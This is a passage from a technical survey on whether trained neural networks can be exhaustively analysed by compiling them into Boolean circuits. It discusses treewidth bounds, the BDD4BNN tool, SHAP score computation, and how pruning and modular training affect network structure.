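A Boolean circuit with low treewidth can be compiled into a small d-DNNF. Simone Bova and Stefan Szeider proved that every Boolean circuit with n inputs and treewidth k has an equivalent d-DNNF of size f(k) × n. But f is doubly exponential, like 2^(2^k), and they gave no bound on the time needed to build the d-DNNF. In *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)*, Amarilli, Monet and Senellart (2017) gave a construction whose running time is linear in the size of the tree decomposition and grows only slightly faster than 2^(4k) with its width. At k = 10, 2^(2^k) is about 10^308, while 2^(4k) is about 10^12. In *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters*, Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues (2018) then reduced the size of the resulting d-DNNF so that, for a given treewidth, it depends only on the number of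 inputs, as in Bova and Szeider's theorem.

The construction goes through all the settings of the gates in each bag. If a setting makes an OR gate 1, at least one of the gate's inputs must be 1, and that input may be in a different bag. So the construction also records which gates still lack an input that justifies their value. This takes one extra bit per gate, and it lets a gate have thousands of inputs without them all being in one bag. A neuron with a threshold needs a count instead of this bit. We can build the count from AND and OR gates, but a count up to m adds about log₂ m gates to the bag for each neuron in it, which turns 2^(4k) into a power of m that grows with k.

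For comparison, Amarilli and colleagues cite a bound of about 2^(3k²) for passing messages on the original circuit, or 2^300 at k = 10. Compilation avoids the square in the exponent, but so does splitting large gates along the tree decomposition, as Bienstock and Muñoz do, so the main benefit of compilation is a circuit that we can reuse.

Amarilli and colleagues also prove lower bounds for formulas that are an AND of ORs without negations. If each OR is short and each variable occurs only a few times, every d-DNNF for the formula has a size exponential in the formula's treewidth, so a better compiler would not help. The result does not carry over directly to neural networks, because a network with a complicated graph can compute a simple function. A network with high treewidth is not guaranteed to have a small compiled circuit, but it may still have one.

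### Compiled digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues tested compilation on networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in 16 by 16 pixel black-and-white images. A 3 by 3 filter moves across the image two pixels at a time, which gives a 7 by 7 grid of neurons. A 2 by 2 filter reduces this to a 3 by 3 grid, and one output neuron reads all nine values. The researchers trained the networks with smooth activation functions, then replaced these with step functions so that every neuron outputs 0 or 1.

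Each neuron was first compiled into a decision diagram. Once some of a neuron's inputs are set, its response to the rest depends only on how much of the threshold remains, so the diagram can merge all the cases with the same remainder. The diagrams were then connected in the same way as the neurons, and the result was converted gate by gate into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but the SDD can still grow exponentially over a long series of such steps.

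A network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy on test images compiled to an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Two networks for distinguishing 1 from 2 had the same architecture but started training from different random weights. The first reached 98.18% accuracy and compiled to 1,298 nodes, while the second reached 96.93% and compiled to 203 nodes.

Shi and colleagues used the compiled circuits to compute exact results about all 2^256 possible images. To measure robustness, they started with the set of all images that a network assigns to one class. They removed every image that changing one pixel could move out of the set, counted those that remained, and repeated this until none were left. On average, it took 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's answer and 3.62 to alter the second's. The most robust images withstood any 26 changes in the first network and any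 12 in the second, even though the two networks have similar accuracy.

However, almost all of the 2^256 images look like random noise. On the test images, which are real digits, the averages were only 4.47 and 2.61. We may therefore learn little about the inputs that matter in practice from an exact answer about every input, unless we restrict or weight the inputs.

Shi and colleagues also used the SDDs to explain the network's outputs. For one image of a 0, three white pixels are enough to make the network output 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. They used this to draw an image that looks like a 1 but that the network must classify as a 0. They also identified pixels that can change the output in only one direction, and others that never affect it.

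These networks were favourable cases. No neuron has more than nine inputs, and the network graph has treewidth between 6 and 11 if we leave out the neurons and pixels that have no path to the output. The lower bound comes from a 6 by 6 grid of first-layer neurons, in which neighbours share pixels. The upper bound comes from sweeping across that grid one neuron at a time. With one bit per value, a treewidth in this range is well within the feasible part of the table.

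A single neuron that reads all 256 pixels was harder to compile, although its network graph has treewidth 1. If the weights are whole numbers, the decision diagram has at most about nW nodes, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Each extra decimal digit of precision multiplies W by about ten. In telling images of 0 from images of 1, one digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy and two gave 98.6%. With five digits of precision, all ten runs exhausted the available memory. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) cites a result that some threshold functions have no small ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD).

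### Counting errors in binarized networks

The first verifiers for binarized networks checked whether a network had any bad inputs. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) translated a network exactly into a Boolean formula, so that a SAT solver could search for such an input. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) also used a formula, but to estimate the number of bad inputs, with a chosen margin of error and level of confidence.

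*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that obtains exact counts with decision diagrams. The tool first reverses every input that has a weight of −1, so that each neuron only checks whether at least t of its n inputs are on. A diagram for this has about t(n − t) nodes, or roughly 154,000 for a neuron that needs 392 of 784 pixels to be on. The tool then combines the diagrams layer by layer. The next table shows the results for classifiers of shrunken digit images, covering every possible input, with an eight-hour limit.

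| Inputs | Hidden layers | Possible inputs | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 512 | almost 0 | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 65,536 | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 7 × 10^10 | 3 hours | 153 million |
| 64 | 10 | 2 × 10^19 | over 8 hours | unfinished |

A computer that tested ten million inputs per second could try all of the fourth network's inputs in about two hours, so compiling that network was no faster than brute force. The network also classified only 27% of test digits correctly.

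BDD4BNN did much better on small regions around a given image. One network had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons, and classified 88% of test digits correctly. For each of ten images, BDD4BNN covered all of the roughly 3 × 10^14 images that differ from it in at most six pixels, taking four minutes on average. For eight of the ten, it proved that no such change alters the network's answer. Each region is still a tiny fraction of the 10^236 possible images.

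On problems that both tools solved, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than the 2019 estimator. Of the estimator's 115 results, 26 (23%) fell outside the chosen margin of error, close to the 20% that its confidence setting allowed.

### Shapley scores

Compiled circuits can also show how much each input contributed to a decision. The usual measure is the *Shapley score*. If all inputs start unknown and are revealed one at a time, an input's score is how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over all possible orders.

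For the majority neuron with A = B = C = 1, the expected output starts at ½ if all settings are equally likely. Revealing the first input raises it to ¾, the second raises it to 1, and the third changes nothing. Each input is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each has a SHAP score of (¼ + ¼ + 0)/3 = 1/6. A direct calculation for n inputs must consider 2^n sets of known inputs. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) shows that the scores can be computed in polynomial time on deterministic and decomposable circuits.

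In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León (2023) compiled a binary network with 13 inputs and 13 hidden neurons that predicts whether the houses in a block have a high value. They translated the network into a formula, then an SDD, and finally a circuit that gave Shap scores much faster than the direct method. But 13 binary inputs have only 8,192 settings, so this experiment does not show that compilation works for networks too large to enumerate.

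*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) identifies which features of a binarized network make exact SHAP scores hard to compute. The problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so limiting the depth does not help. Limiting the layer width W makes it solvable in polynomial time. The method compiles the network into a *tensor train*, a chain of small tables, each linked to the next. This takes time R^W times a polynomial, where R is the largest number of inputs that any neuron needs to switch on. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in W and R together.

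### What stops these tools

The factor R^W, which comes from the running sums inside the neurons, explains why BDD4BNN could fail on a network with 64 inputs and only ten hidden neurons. Every edge of the network graph ends at a hidden neuron, so the graph's treewidth is 10, and a table with one bit per vertex would have only 2,048 rows. But the table must also track a running sum for each of the ten neurons. If each neuron switches on at about half of its 64 inputs, R^W is 32^10, or about 10^15.

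Zhang and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons per layer has the greatest effect on their tool's performance. When layers are too wide, the diagram usually no longer fits in memory. With changes of up to six pixels, the tool ran out of memory on all ten images for a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, but finished every time for the 784-input network with a first layer of 30 neurons.

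Compilers for general Boolean formulas can also fail on problems with only a few hundred variables. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that d4, an exact compiler for d-DNNF, can handle 6 by 6 Sudoku but not 9 by 9, and that no SDD compiler can handle even 6 by 6. These puzzles have 216 and 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each cell.

Verification methods that do no counting can handle much larger quantised networks. In 2025 work on bit-flip attacks, Zhang and colleagues verified networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons, compared with 200 for BDD4BNN. Their tool checks whether an attacker who flips a few bits of the stored weights could change the network's answer anywhere in a region of inputs. It first computes a range that must contain every possible output. If that does not settle the question, it passes an exact version of the problem to an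 integer programming solver.

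## Does the sparsity of trained networks lower their treewidth?

Sparsity lowers treewidth by a much smaller proportion than it lowers the number of weights. Trained networks can lose many of their weights with a modest drop in performance, but a layer that keeps only 1% of its connections can still have about 80% of its original treewidth if those connections are well spread.

### How many weights can pruning remove?

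One-shot pruning scores every weight, for instance by its absolute value, and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero in a single step. Gradual pruning removes a few weights at a time and trains the rest between removals so that they can compensate for the removed ones.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight language model with about 7 billion weights. The table shows the model's perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. SparseGPT is a widely used one-shot method.

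| Weights removed | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, then retraining | Gradual pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | no valid result | 35.53 | 19.67 |

The gradual method removes weights in 50 steps and then trains the remaining ones further. At 95% sparsity this took 10.3 hours on four processors, compared with 15 minutes on one processor for SparseGPT alone. Larger models tolerate pruning better. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed 90% of the weights with a gradual method that needs less computation, and reached a perplexity of 20.98 for the 7-billion-weight model, 17.50 for the 13-billion-weight model and 11.69 for the 70-billion-weight model.

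Pruning does more damage than perplexity shows. Jang and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-8B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Its accuracy fell from 87.64% to 28.05% with 70% of the weights removed, and to 2.35% with 90% removed. One problem was to calculate the pay for a 45-hour week with five hours of overtime. The 70% sparse model worked out the overtime rate correctly but added only one hour of overtime pay, and the 95% sparse model repeated phrases from the question.

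Multiple-choice tests show a smaller drop, partly because random guessing already earns points, about 36% on average across seven such tests. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) gives the unpruned LLaMA-2-7B an average of 59.67% on these tests, and Jang and colleagues' version scored 52.06% at 70% sparsity and 42.34% at 90%. One-shot pruning is tolerable only at lower sparsity. SparseGPT averaged 56.31% on the same tests at 50% sparsity, but *OPTIMA* (2025) reports that the same pruning cut another LLaMA model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.57% to 51.32%.

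Small image classifiers can lose more of their weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, ten outputs and about 266,000 weights. They removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each hidden layer and 10% in the output layer, reset the others to their values before training, trained the network again, and repeated this process. The classifier was as accurate as the original with 3.6% of its weights left, and about 0.3 percentage points more accurate with 13.5% left. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a *winning ticket* because it needs its original starting values. With new random starting values, accuracy fell below that of the original network when about 21% of the weights were left.

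### Few edges, high treewidth

A graph's treewidth is at least its number of edges divided by its number of vertices. To see why, note that a graph of treewidth k has a vertex with at most k neighbours. Removing that vertex deletes at most k edges and can't raise the treewidth, so we can repeat the step until no vertices are left. A graph with n vertices and treewidth k therefore has at most kn edges.

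The smallest weight matrices that pruning targets in LLaMA-2-7B connect 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others. If pruning removes 90% of the model's weights, at least one matrix must keep at least 10% of its own. Even if that matrix is one of the smallest, its graph has about 1.7 million edges or more on 8,192 vertices. The treewidth is therefore at least 205, whichever weights survive.

The true value is usually much higher, as random graphs show. Lee, Lee and Oum (2010), in *Rank-width of Random Graphs*, consider n vertices that have c neighbours each on average, with edges placed at random. As n grows, they find a sharp change at c = 1:

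- If c is less than 1, the treewidth is almost certainly at most 2, because every connected piece contains at most one cycle.
- If c is greater than 1, the treewidth is almost certainly at least a fixed fraction of n, which depends on c.

Three edges per vertex are more than enough for a random graph's treewidth to grow in proportion to its size. Ton Kloks proved this for average degrees above 2.36. The treewidth is this large because the graph's largest connected piece contains an expander, which is a sparse graph without small separators.

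Sparsity alone guarantees low treewidth only when a graph is nearly a tree. *A note on the width of sparse random graphs* (2022) uses the fact that adding one edge raises the treewidth by at most one, so a tree with m extra edges has treewidth at most m + 1. Pruned language models are far from being trees. If we count each output of a weight matrix as a neuron, LLaMA-2-7B has about 1.4 million neurons per token. At 99% sparsity it still has about 65 million weights, so each neuron has about 95 neighbours on average. To bring that average below 1, pruning would have to remove about 99.99% of the weights. Removing them at random would split the network into small pieces and leave most inputs with no path to the output.

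### The spectral bound

For a particular graph, we can get a lower bound from the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix. This matrix has each vertex's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every two vertices joined by an edge, and 0 everywhere else. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0. The second smallest, λ₂, is large when the graph is hard to cut into big parts. If no vertex has more than Δ neighbours, a bound that Chandran and Subramanian proved in 2003 is

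treewidth ≥ 3nλ₂ / (4Δ + 8λ₂) − 1.

Gima, Hanaka and colleagues (2024), in *An improved spectral lower bound of treewidth*, strengthen this to

treewidth ≥ nλ₂ / (Δ + λ₂) − 1.

The proof uses the fact that a graph of treewidth k has a set S of at most k + 1 vertices whose removal leaves three groups (some possibly empty) with no edges between them, each containing at most half of the remaining vertices. It places S at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and each group at a single point on the circle, with the three points chosen so that the positions of all the vertices add up to zero. This is possible because no group contains more than half of the remaining vertices. A standard property of λ₂ then implies that the squared lengths of all the edges add up to at least λ₂ × (n − |S|). Only edges between S and the groups have nonzero length. There are at most Δ|S| of them, each of length 1, so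 Δ|S| is at least λ₂ × (n − |S|). Rearranging this gives the bound.

A graph with 1,000 vertices and ten neighbours per vertex has only 5,000 edges, about 1% of the 499,500 possible, but it can still have a high treewidth. For large graphs of this kind, λ₂ can't be much more than 10 − 2√9 = 4. If λ₂ is 4, the treewidth is at least 165.7 by the older bound and at least 284.7 by the newer one. By the newer bound, with one bit per value, the largest table would have at least 2^286 rows, or about 10^86.

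The next table applies both arguments to a weight matrix between two layers of 4,096 neurons, which has treewidth 4,096 before pruning. The third column holds for any arrangement of the surviving weights. The last column assumes that every neuron keeps the same number of connections and that the graph expands about as well as possible.

| Weights removed | Connections per neuron | Treewidth at least, any arrangement | Treewidth at least, near-optimal expansion |
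|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,229 | 615 | about 3,970 |
| 90% | 410 | 205 | about 3,880 |
| 95% | 205 | 103 | about 3,790 |
| 99% | 41 | 21 | about 3,350 |

The arrangement of the weights therefore matters much more than their number. At 99% sparsity, exhaustive analysis would be feasible for a binary network with a treewidth of 21, but it is infeasible for any network with a treewidth of 3,350. The same calculation applies to networks that have few nonzero weights from the start of training, such as weight-sparse transformers.

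Pruning simplifies the constraint graph. A neuron and its 4,096 inputs form a clique of 4,097 variables, which shrinks to about 42 at 99% sparsity. The sum inside the neuron also needs six or seven fewer bits. But pruning doesn't reduce b, the number of bits in each value that neurons pass to one another. Jang and colleagues rounded the surviving weights of a 90% sparse Qwen3-8B to 4 bits, which raised its perplexity by only 0.18, but rounding the weights doesn't reduce b either.

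### Removing neurons instead of scattered weights

We can also remove 90% of the weights in the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by deleting nine in ten of the neurons on one side. The remaining 410 neurons keep all their connections, and the treewidth falls to 410. Deleting whole neurons narrows the layer, which lowers the upper bounds that depend on its width. Scattered pruning leaves almost every neuron in place, so those bounds stay the same.

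Models tolerate *structured pruning*, which removes whole units such as neurons or attention heads, less well than the removal of individual weights. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tests structured pruning methods at sparsity levels from 50% to 99%. At the high end, most of them either produced models with infinite perplexity or failed to finish. The paper's own method reached higher sparsity, but it also failed at 99% on the smaller Qwen3 models.

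Training a smaller network from the start also gives narrow layers, and the result is only a little worse than a larger network pruned to about the same number of nonzero weights. Jang and colleagues compared the two approaches. OPT-1.3B, with 90.5% of its weights removed, reached a perplexity of 25.23, against 27.60 for the unpruned OPT-125M. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, 67% of them removed, reached 12.03, against 12.87 for an unpruned one with 0.5 billion.

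The pruned models are slightly better, but they may be much harder to decompose. The dense OPT-125M represents each token as 768 numbers, and none of its weight matrices has a treewidth above 768. The pruned OPT-1.3B uses 2,048 numbers per token, and if its surviving weights expand near-optimally, one of its square matrices still has a treewidth of about 1,900. The small dense model would then be the better choice for exhaustive analysis, although a treewidth of 768 is also far too high.

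### Which connections does pruning leave?

The last column of the table assumes near-optimal expansion, and several groups have tested whether pruned networks have it. Their standard is the *Ramanujan graph*, which has this expansion. In a Ramanujan graph, every vertex has d neighbours, and every eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix other than d and −d is at most 2√(d − 1) in absolute value. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of joined vertices and a 0 elsewhere.

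In *A Study on the Ramanujan Graph Property of Winning Lottery Tickets*, Pal, Biswas and colleagues (2022) treat each layer of a winning ticket as a bipartite graph and check whether it meets the Ramanujan condition. They then prune one layer at a time while preserving this condition, and report that doing so improves the performance of existing pruning methods. They want expansion because it lets information flow freely through a sparse network, but a graph with strong expansion has no small separators.

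The test is hard to apply to pruned layers because they are irregular. Some neurons keep many connections and others few, so there is no single d, and researchers use the average instead. Hoang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Pruning at Initialization through the Lens of Ramanujan Graph*, show that this makes the test too strict for very sparse layers, so it can reject graphs that expand well. They studied methods that prune a network before training. Among networks of equal sparsity, passing the ordinary test had no significant relationship to accuracy. They then took regular subgraphs of each layer, measured how far each was inside the Ramanujan limit, and averaged the results. This average correlated strongly with accuracy at high sparsity.

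It makes sense to examine a network's subgraphs, because a single large subgraph with good expansion is enough to give the whole network high treewidth.

*Don't Just Prune by Magnitude! Your Mask Topology is Another Secret Weapon*, by Hoang, Kundu and colleagues, gives some evidence the other way. The study followed image classifiers that had only 1% of their possible weights throughout training. The training procedure repeatedly removed the smallest weights and added new connections at random. The researchers saved the pattern of connections every 1,500 training steps, trained each saved network fully, and compared its accuracy with its expansion. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, accuracy had a correlation of −0.85 with the ordinary Ramanujan margin, so the more accurate networks tended to have layers that, taken whole, expanded less well. The average over regular subgraphs rose with accuracy,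 as in the earlier study. A measure that also takes the sizes of the weights into account had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, but treewidth doesn't depend on those sizes.

The negative correlation might mean that training tends to produce patterns that are slightly easier to cut. But it shows only the direction of the trend, so the treewidth could have fallen by 1% or by half.

In *Understanding Sparse Neural Networks from their Topology via Multipartite Graph Representations* (2023), Cunegatti, Farina and colleagues doubt that expansion measures add much to a count of weights. They trained 1,260 sparse image classifiers, three for each combination of four architectures, three datasets, seven pruning methods and five sparsity levels. Across the layers of a network, the expansion measures closely followed density, the share of weights that remain.

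The researchers then tried to rank pruning methods by expected accuracy and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by its agreement with the true order. On average, the three expansion measures did better than density on two architectures and worse on the other two. For ResNet-32 they scored between 0.29 and 0.49, against 0.25 for density, but for the six-layer network Conv-6 they scored between 0.52 and 0.70, against 0.72. Expansion was more useful at 98% sparsity, where it beat density on three of the four architectures.

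If a layer's expansion mostly follows its density, pruning probably doesn't gather the surviving connections into groups that are easy to separate. Hoang, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that also suggests this. When a method prunes before training, randomly shuffling the positions of the surviving connections within each layer has little effect on accuracy. The shuffled layers are random graphs with the same number of edges, so they should have high treewidth. But if accuracy depends little on where the connections are, a pattern with small separators might work equally well.

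In *Sparse Neural Architectures and Deterministic Ramanujan Graphs*, Biswas, Kalra and colleagues deliberately give sparse networks high expansion by constructing them from Ramanujan graphs before training. They report performance comparable to that of dense networks. This shows that networks with high expansion can perform well, but not that high expansion is necessary.

A *graphon* is a function W(x, y) that gives the density of connections between position x in one layer and position y in the next. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2025) proposes, with experimental evidence, that as networks get wider at a fixed sparsity, the pattern of connections in each pruned layer approaches a particular graphon, which depends only on the architecture, the sparsity and the pruning method. Random pruning, for example, gives a constant function.

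Since the limit has a fixed density, the number of edges grows with the square of the layer width, and the lower bound on treewidth from counting edges grows in proportion to the width. Doubling a network's width and pruning it to the same density therefore doubles this bound. A graphon could still show that the edges are arranged favourably. If it were zero outside a few blocks, the layer would split into nearly separate parts, each with a smaller treewidth than the whole.

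### Measuring the treewidth of a trained network

We know of no published measurement of the treewidth of a trained network. The closest is in *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs* (2020), which defines a network's width as the largest number of nodes whose values a computer must keep in memory at once while it evaluates the network in a given order. Pathwidth is the smallest such number over all orders, so this width is an upper bound on pathwidth and therefore on treewidth. But it describes graphs that the designers chose before training, not the connections that remained after pruning.

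The digit classifier of Frankle and Carbin would be a good place to start. Its treewidth before pruning is 310, by the same argument that gave 42 for the smaller digit classifier. After pruning to 3.6% of the weights, counting edges shows only that the treewidth is at least 8. If the roughly 8,300 weights left in the first layer were spread evenly and formed a near-optimal expander graph, the bound of Gima and colleagues would put the treewidth above 220. The pruned graph has fewer than 1,200 vertices, so an ordinary computer could considerably narrow the range of possible treewidths.

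The first step would be to delete every neuron that has no path from an input or no path to an output, since it can't affect the result. This matters most at high sparsity, where Cunegatti and colleagues found that networks start to become disconnected. The min-degree and min-fill rules would then give upper bounds on the treewidth.

One can find a lower bound on a graph's treewidth by repeatedly merging the vertex with the fewest neighbours into one of those neighbours. Every graph in the resulting sequence is a minor of the original, so if each of its vertices has at least δ neighbours, the original graph's treewidth is at least δ. The bound is the largest such δ in the sequence.

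The spectral bound can be weak on irregular graphs. A single neuron with one connection keeps λ₂ at or below 1. If such a graph has 1,000 vertices, one of them with 100 neighbours, the bound is below 9, even if the rest of the graph is an excellent expander. It is better to remove the weakly connected vertices and the largest hubs first, then apply the bound to the remaining subgraph. Any lower bound on the subgraph's treewidth also holds for the whole network. For the same reason, one could test a single weight matrix of a language model before trying the full graph.

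Silviu Maniu, Pierre Senellart and Suraj Jog used heuristic upper and lower bounds in 2019 to estimate the treewidth of 25 real-world datasets. A graph is planar if it can be drawn without crossing lines, and road maps are almost planar because few roads cross without meeting. The treewidth of a planar graph grows at most with the square root of the number of vertices, so a planar map with a million junctions has a treewidth of at most a few thousand. A fully connected layer of a neural network, by contrast, has no geometry that limits which neurons a surviving weight can connect.

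The measurement would also need a baseline. For each pruned network, one could shuffle the positions of the surviving weights within each layer and run the same procedure on the shuffled copies. If the trained pattern had a treewidth of 60 and the shuffled copies had about 220, the reduction would come from how training and pruning arranged the connections, since each layer has the same number of weights in both.

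## Are trained networks modular enough to be cut into parts?

Trained networks are usually a little more modular than chance, but far too little to cut them into parts small enough for exhaustive analysis. Some training methods produce networks that look far more modular, but the usual modularity scores measure the strength or number of connections between modules. Treewidth depends on how many neurons those connections involve, even when the connections are weak.

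### What modularity would have to deliver

If removing s vertices from a graph leaves separate parts, each of treewidth at most t, then the whole graph has treewidth at most s + t. We can build a tree decomposition of the whole graph by taking one for each part, adding the s removed vertices to every bag, and linking the trees together. Each bag had at most t + 1 vertices before this step, so it now has at most s + t + 1.

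The removed vertices are the interface between the modules, so both the interface and the inside of each module have to be small. At the limit of 2^36 rows per table, s + t can be at most 35 for a binary network and 3 for one with 8-bit values. The restriction is looser when the modules form a chain, because each bag then has to include only the interfaces of its own module. Ten modules in a chain, with five interface neurons between each pair of neighbours, have s = 45, but their treewidth is at most t + 10.

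To separate two modules, we must remove the neuron on at least one end of every connection between them. A thousand connections that all end at the same three neurons add only 3 to s, while a hundred connections that share no neurons add 100. If connections join only neighbouring layers, then by Kőnig's theorem the smallest possible s for a given set of modules equals the size of the largest set of connections between modules that share no neurons, which a computer can find quickly.

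The usual score for modularity is Newman's Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share we would expect if the same connections joined vertices at random. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and the maximum is close to 1.

A network can have a high modularity Q and still have a large treewidth. For example, two layers of 10,000 neurons each can be divided into 1,000 modules, each containing ten neurons from each layer. Inside a module, every first-layer neuron connects to every second-layer neuron, which makes 100 connections. Each module also has one connection to each of ten other modules. There are then 100,000 connections inside modules and only 5,000 between them, so Q is 0.95. A single module has a treewidth of only 10. But merging each module into one vertex gives a graph of 1,000 vertices with ten neighbours each. If this graph is a near-optimal expander,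 its treewidth is at least 285, and the network's treewidth is at least as large as the graph's.

The modules themselves can also be too large. Ten separate blocks, each with 100 neurons fully connected to 100 others, have a Q of 0.9 and an empty interface, but the treewidth is 100.

### How clusterable are trained networks?

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided image classifiers into 12 clusters with an algorithm that looks for strong connections inside clusters and weak ones between them. They scored each division by its *normalised cut*:

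n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total absolute weight of the connections that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total absolute weight attached to its neurons, with connections inside the cluster counted once for each end. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of weight that runs between clusters. (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) includes an extra factor of ½ in the n-cut, so its scores are not directly comparable.)

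Any uneven set of weights can be clustered to some degree, so Filan and colleagues also clustered copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer. They used 50 shuffled copies of each smaller network and 100 of each ImageNet network. The digit classifier in the table has four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruning removed 90% of its weights. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step.

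| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight between clusters, trained | Weight between clusters, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
| Digit classifier, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| Digit classifier, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% | 84% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% | 66% |
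| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

The effect is consistent but small. Each of the first three rows covers five trained networks, and every one was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Yet the difference is at most about seven percentage points, and the small convolutional network was less clusterable than its copies. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but so do its shuffled copies, so nearly all of its clusterability comes from how its designers arranged the layers. In the convolutional networks, each vertex of the graph is a whole channel, which stands for a grid of neurons, so even a small interface between channels can contain thousands of neurons.

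The pruned digit classifier with dropout has about 40,000 connections left. If connections cross between clusters as often as weight does, about 28,000 of them cross. If these crossing connections are also spread evenly over the neurons, Kőnig's theorem gives an interface of about 520 neurons. The unpruned network has a treewidth of 511, so cutting the pruned network into these clusters would gain nothing.

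When the networks are divided into two clusters, only about 17% of the weight crosses between them, but the trained networks did no better than their shuffled copies. For pruned digit classifiers without dropout, the average n-cut was 0.333, against 0.330 for the copies. This result is at least as relevant as the one for 12 clusters, because tree decompositions depend on separators that leave no part with more than half of the remaining vertices.

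### Does pruning create clusters?

Pruning reduced the share of weight between clusters in the digit classifier from 84% to 74%, but most of that reduction also appears in the shuffled copies, so sparsity alone explains much of it. Daniel Filan has pointed out that pruning could in principle leave an expander, which would not be clusterable, and that the pruned networks were more clusterable than random ones with the same weights. Filan doubted that an expander could have the layout of a neural network, but Biswas and colleagues built such networks from Ramanujan graphs.

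Treewidth depends only on which weights are nonzero, so another of the 2021 experiments is more informative. Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights, which changes the strengths of the connections but not their pattern. The shuffled networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, especially when the original had been trained with dropout. Pruning therefore leaves a pattern that is somewhat easier to cluster than a random one. The trained networks were more clusterable still, so part of their advantage in the table comes from the sizes of the weights, and that part can't lower the treewidth.

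Clusters seem to develop as a network learns. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, had an n-cut of 9.34 after pruning, against 9.33 for shuffled copies. Networks that memorised a smaller random set had an n-cut of 8.75, against 9.15 for shuffled copies.

The task also affects how modular a network is. In one dataset, each image showed two narrow digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Different neurons could process the two halves separately, and the pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the n-cut was 8.92, against 9.04 for shuffled copies.

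### Training for modularity

Several groups have tried to make networks more modular during training. Filan and colleagues tested two methods. One adds a penalty based on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, which are small when the graph is easy to divide. The other changes only the starting weights. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6.

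*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space. The training penalty for a connection is its absolute weight times its length, so long connections have to be useful enough to offset the penalty. The method also occasionally swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the connections.

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) trained a network briefly, divided one layer into four clusters, and penalised the weights between clusters for the rest of training. Golechha withdrew this version in 2025 because its content and author list had changed. Its replacement, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), extends the method to language models.

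| Method | Network and task | Performance, ordinary → modular | Modularity, ordinary → modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty | 3 hidden layers of 64, small digit images, pruned | 93.4% → 89.6% | 59% → 46% of weight between clusters |
| Tagged starting weights | 4 hidden layers of 256, digits, pruned | 98.4% → 98.3% | 74% → 48% of weight between clusters |
| Brain-inspired | fully connected, digits | 98.5% → 98.2% | Q from 0.07 to 0.24 |
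| Brain-inspired | 2 hidden layers, addition modulo 59 | 100% → 100% | Q from 0.19 to 0.54 |
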